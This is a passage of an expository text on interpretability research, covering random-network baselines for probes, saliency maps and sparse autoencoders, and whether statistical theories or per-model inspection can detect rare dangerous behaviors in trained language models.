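The example with the variable u also shows why a successful probe can mislead. A random layer passes on much of the information in its input, so a probe may read a concept from a network that has never learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, whose weights were random. A probe predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. (The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found regions of its brain that seemed to respond.)

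Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 86% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. As a baseline, probes on 19 randomly drawn networks with the same architecture average 80%, with a maximum of 83%. Training then accounts for at most about 6 of the 36 points above chance. If the trained model were just another random draw, it would still rank first of the 20 one time in 20.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of test widely known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in 2018. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's decision. When they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced very similar maps, so those maps cannot explain what the classifier has learned.

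The test has since reached language models. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token in each layer as a long list of numbers. Many researchers suspect that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists, with only a few concepts active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions. It approximates each list **x** as

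$$\mathbf x\approx\sum_j z_j\,\mathbf d_j,$$

where the learned directions **d**_j greatly outnumber the dimensions and most of the coefficients z_j are zero. Each coefficient is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with Gaussian random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token. They also tested the models with their original random weights, from before training. As a control, they fed trained models fresh noise in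 place of every token's embedding, so that a token no longer had a consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, a large language model described 100 latents based on the text that activated them, then tried to use each description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

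One possible reason, according to Heap and colleagues, is that a random network could preserve structure that was already in the language. If the embeddings have the form **x** = **Dz**, with few nonzero entries in **z**, then multiplying by a random matrix **W** gives **Wx** = (**WD**)**z**, which has the same sparse coefficients but new directions. In small simulations, they also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They left open which effect is more important.

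Their data show a difference that the scores don't capture. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but in random models most still responded to only one or a few. For example, one latent in a random network responded to the word "papers", while one in a trained network responded to phrases about economic development. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to varied tokens and still fit their descriptions well.

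Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* emphasized this difference. They accepted the result but argued that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, so the scoring method may explain much of the overlap. They also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version gave many single-token features, and Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the others. This fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. As Heap and colleagues say themselves, the experiment undermines the average score as evidence of learning but doesn't show that the trained models' features are meaningless.

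A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the trained transformer and restricted the autoencoder instead, forcing each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and were just as good for editing facts in the model. But a cosine of 0.8 still lets training choose up to 36% of a direction's squared length. Freezing the directions completely reduced the share of variance that one type of autoencoder reproduced from 0.85 to 0.58 and made editing clearly worse. So the standard tests do detect some learning, though less than one might have assumed.

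They also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions with realistic, very unequal frequencies. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, the type Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

Different baselines answer different questions, and a researcher can choose among several:

| What one randomizes or changes | What a surviving finding suggests |
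|---|---|
| All weights, keeping each matrix's mean and variance | It needs only the architecture, the data and the size of the weights |
| All weights except the embeddings | The embeddings may already contain it |
| The weights of one block of layers | It does not depend on what that block learned |
| The coordinates of the activity, by a random rotation | It does not depend on individual units |
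| The autoencoder's directions | The autoencoder did not have to discover it |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. Doing so shows that training made a difference, but several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Ruling this out requires changing the activity and observing the effect, and even then the network may have several pathways that can each produce the behavior.

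### Typical behavior or single models

Simon and colleagues argue that a science of neural networks should aim at laws of typical behavior, partly because nobody can follow hundreds of billions of parameters one by one. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict aggregate statistics of training, internal activity and performance, and they prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees. They also cite successes, including laws that predict performance from the amount of data and computation, and the transfer of learning rates between model sizes.

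Proponents of such a theory expect it to help with safety by identifying the variables that regulators and engineers should measure. They compare the theory to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology because it tries to work out the computations inside trained networks. They think each field depends on the other. But they expect the theory to fail in small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and a model with a dangerous hidden behavior might be one of these.

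Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves argue in their 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, that understanding the inner workings of AI systems is critical to making them safe. The case for examining each model is strongest for rare behaviors. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in response to one prompt in 10 million. The behavior changes the model's average performance by at most 0.00001%, and a test with 100,000 random prompts has only a 1% chance of revealing it. If people send the model a billion prompts a day, the behavior occurs about 100 times a day. The model's owner could know that 99 of 100 similar training runs would not produce this behavior and still not know whether this run did.

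Examining a model's weights could in principle reveal the behavior before a prompt triggers it. The random-network results show that current methods are far from doing this reliably, since a plausible description of a feature may reveal little about what the model has learned. Researchers who need to examine a particular trained model therefore also have a reason to study random networks.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the properties that matter for safety are nearly the same in every training run. If the rate of a dangerous behavior is the same in all large models trained in a certain way, a statistical law could predict that rate, though perhaps not which prompts cause the behavior. Simon and colleagues report growing evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations, especially as they become larger and better. They caution that how similar the representations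 are is unknown and depends on the measure used. Experiments with many seeds have also found networks that solve the same task in different ways.

### When a large model is trained only once

A statistical claim about an ensemble applies to a single model only if the model belongs to that ensemble. For a trained model, the right ensemble is usually the set of models that the same training procedure would produce from other seeds. The quantity in the claim must also vary little across this ensemble compared with the effect one wants to explain, as it does in the ReLU example. One should also check that the model has the properties the claim depends on, such as the expected realized gain.

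Nobody can directly measure the variation between runs of a large model that is trained only once, but one can train many small models at several widths and see whether the variation shrinks as width grows. If a quantity varies by 8% at a width of 256, 4% at 1,024 and 2% at 4,096, one can reasonably expect about 1% at 16,384. The small models must use a scaling such as the maximal update parameterization, because otherwise width also changes how the models learn. Even then, the extrapolation does not cover abilities that only the large model has.

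Random baselines take much less compute, because drawing new weights for a large model requires no training. If the measured quantity is self-averaging in random networks, a few draws are enough. The model can also be compared with saved copies from earlier in training, which show when a feature appeared. Martin's eigenvalue fits, which his tool WeightWatcher automates, require no training or test data, but at best they indicate how well a layer has learned, not what it computes.

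To interpret a particular direction or output, researchers have to experiment on the model itself. They can find a candidate direction using half of the data and test it on the other half, then remove it from the model's activity and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. Removing random directions of the same size provides a control. For rare behaviors, researchers have to search for the inputs that cause them, because random testing is slow. Even if a behavior never appears, it takes about 30 million random prompts to conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 10 million prompts.
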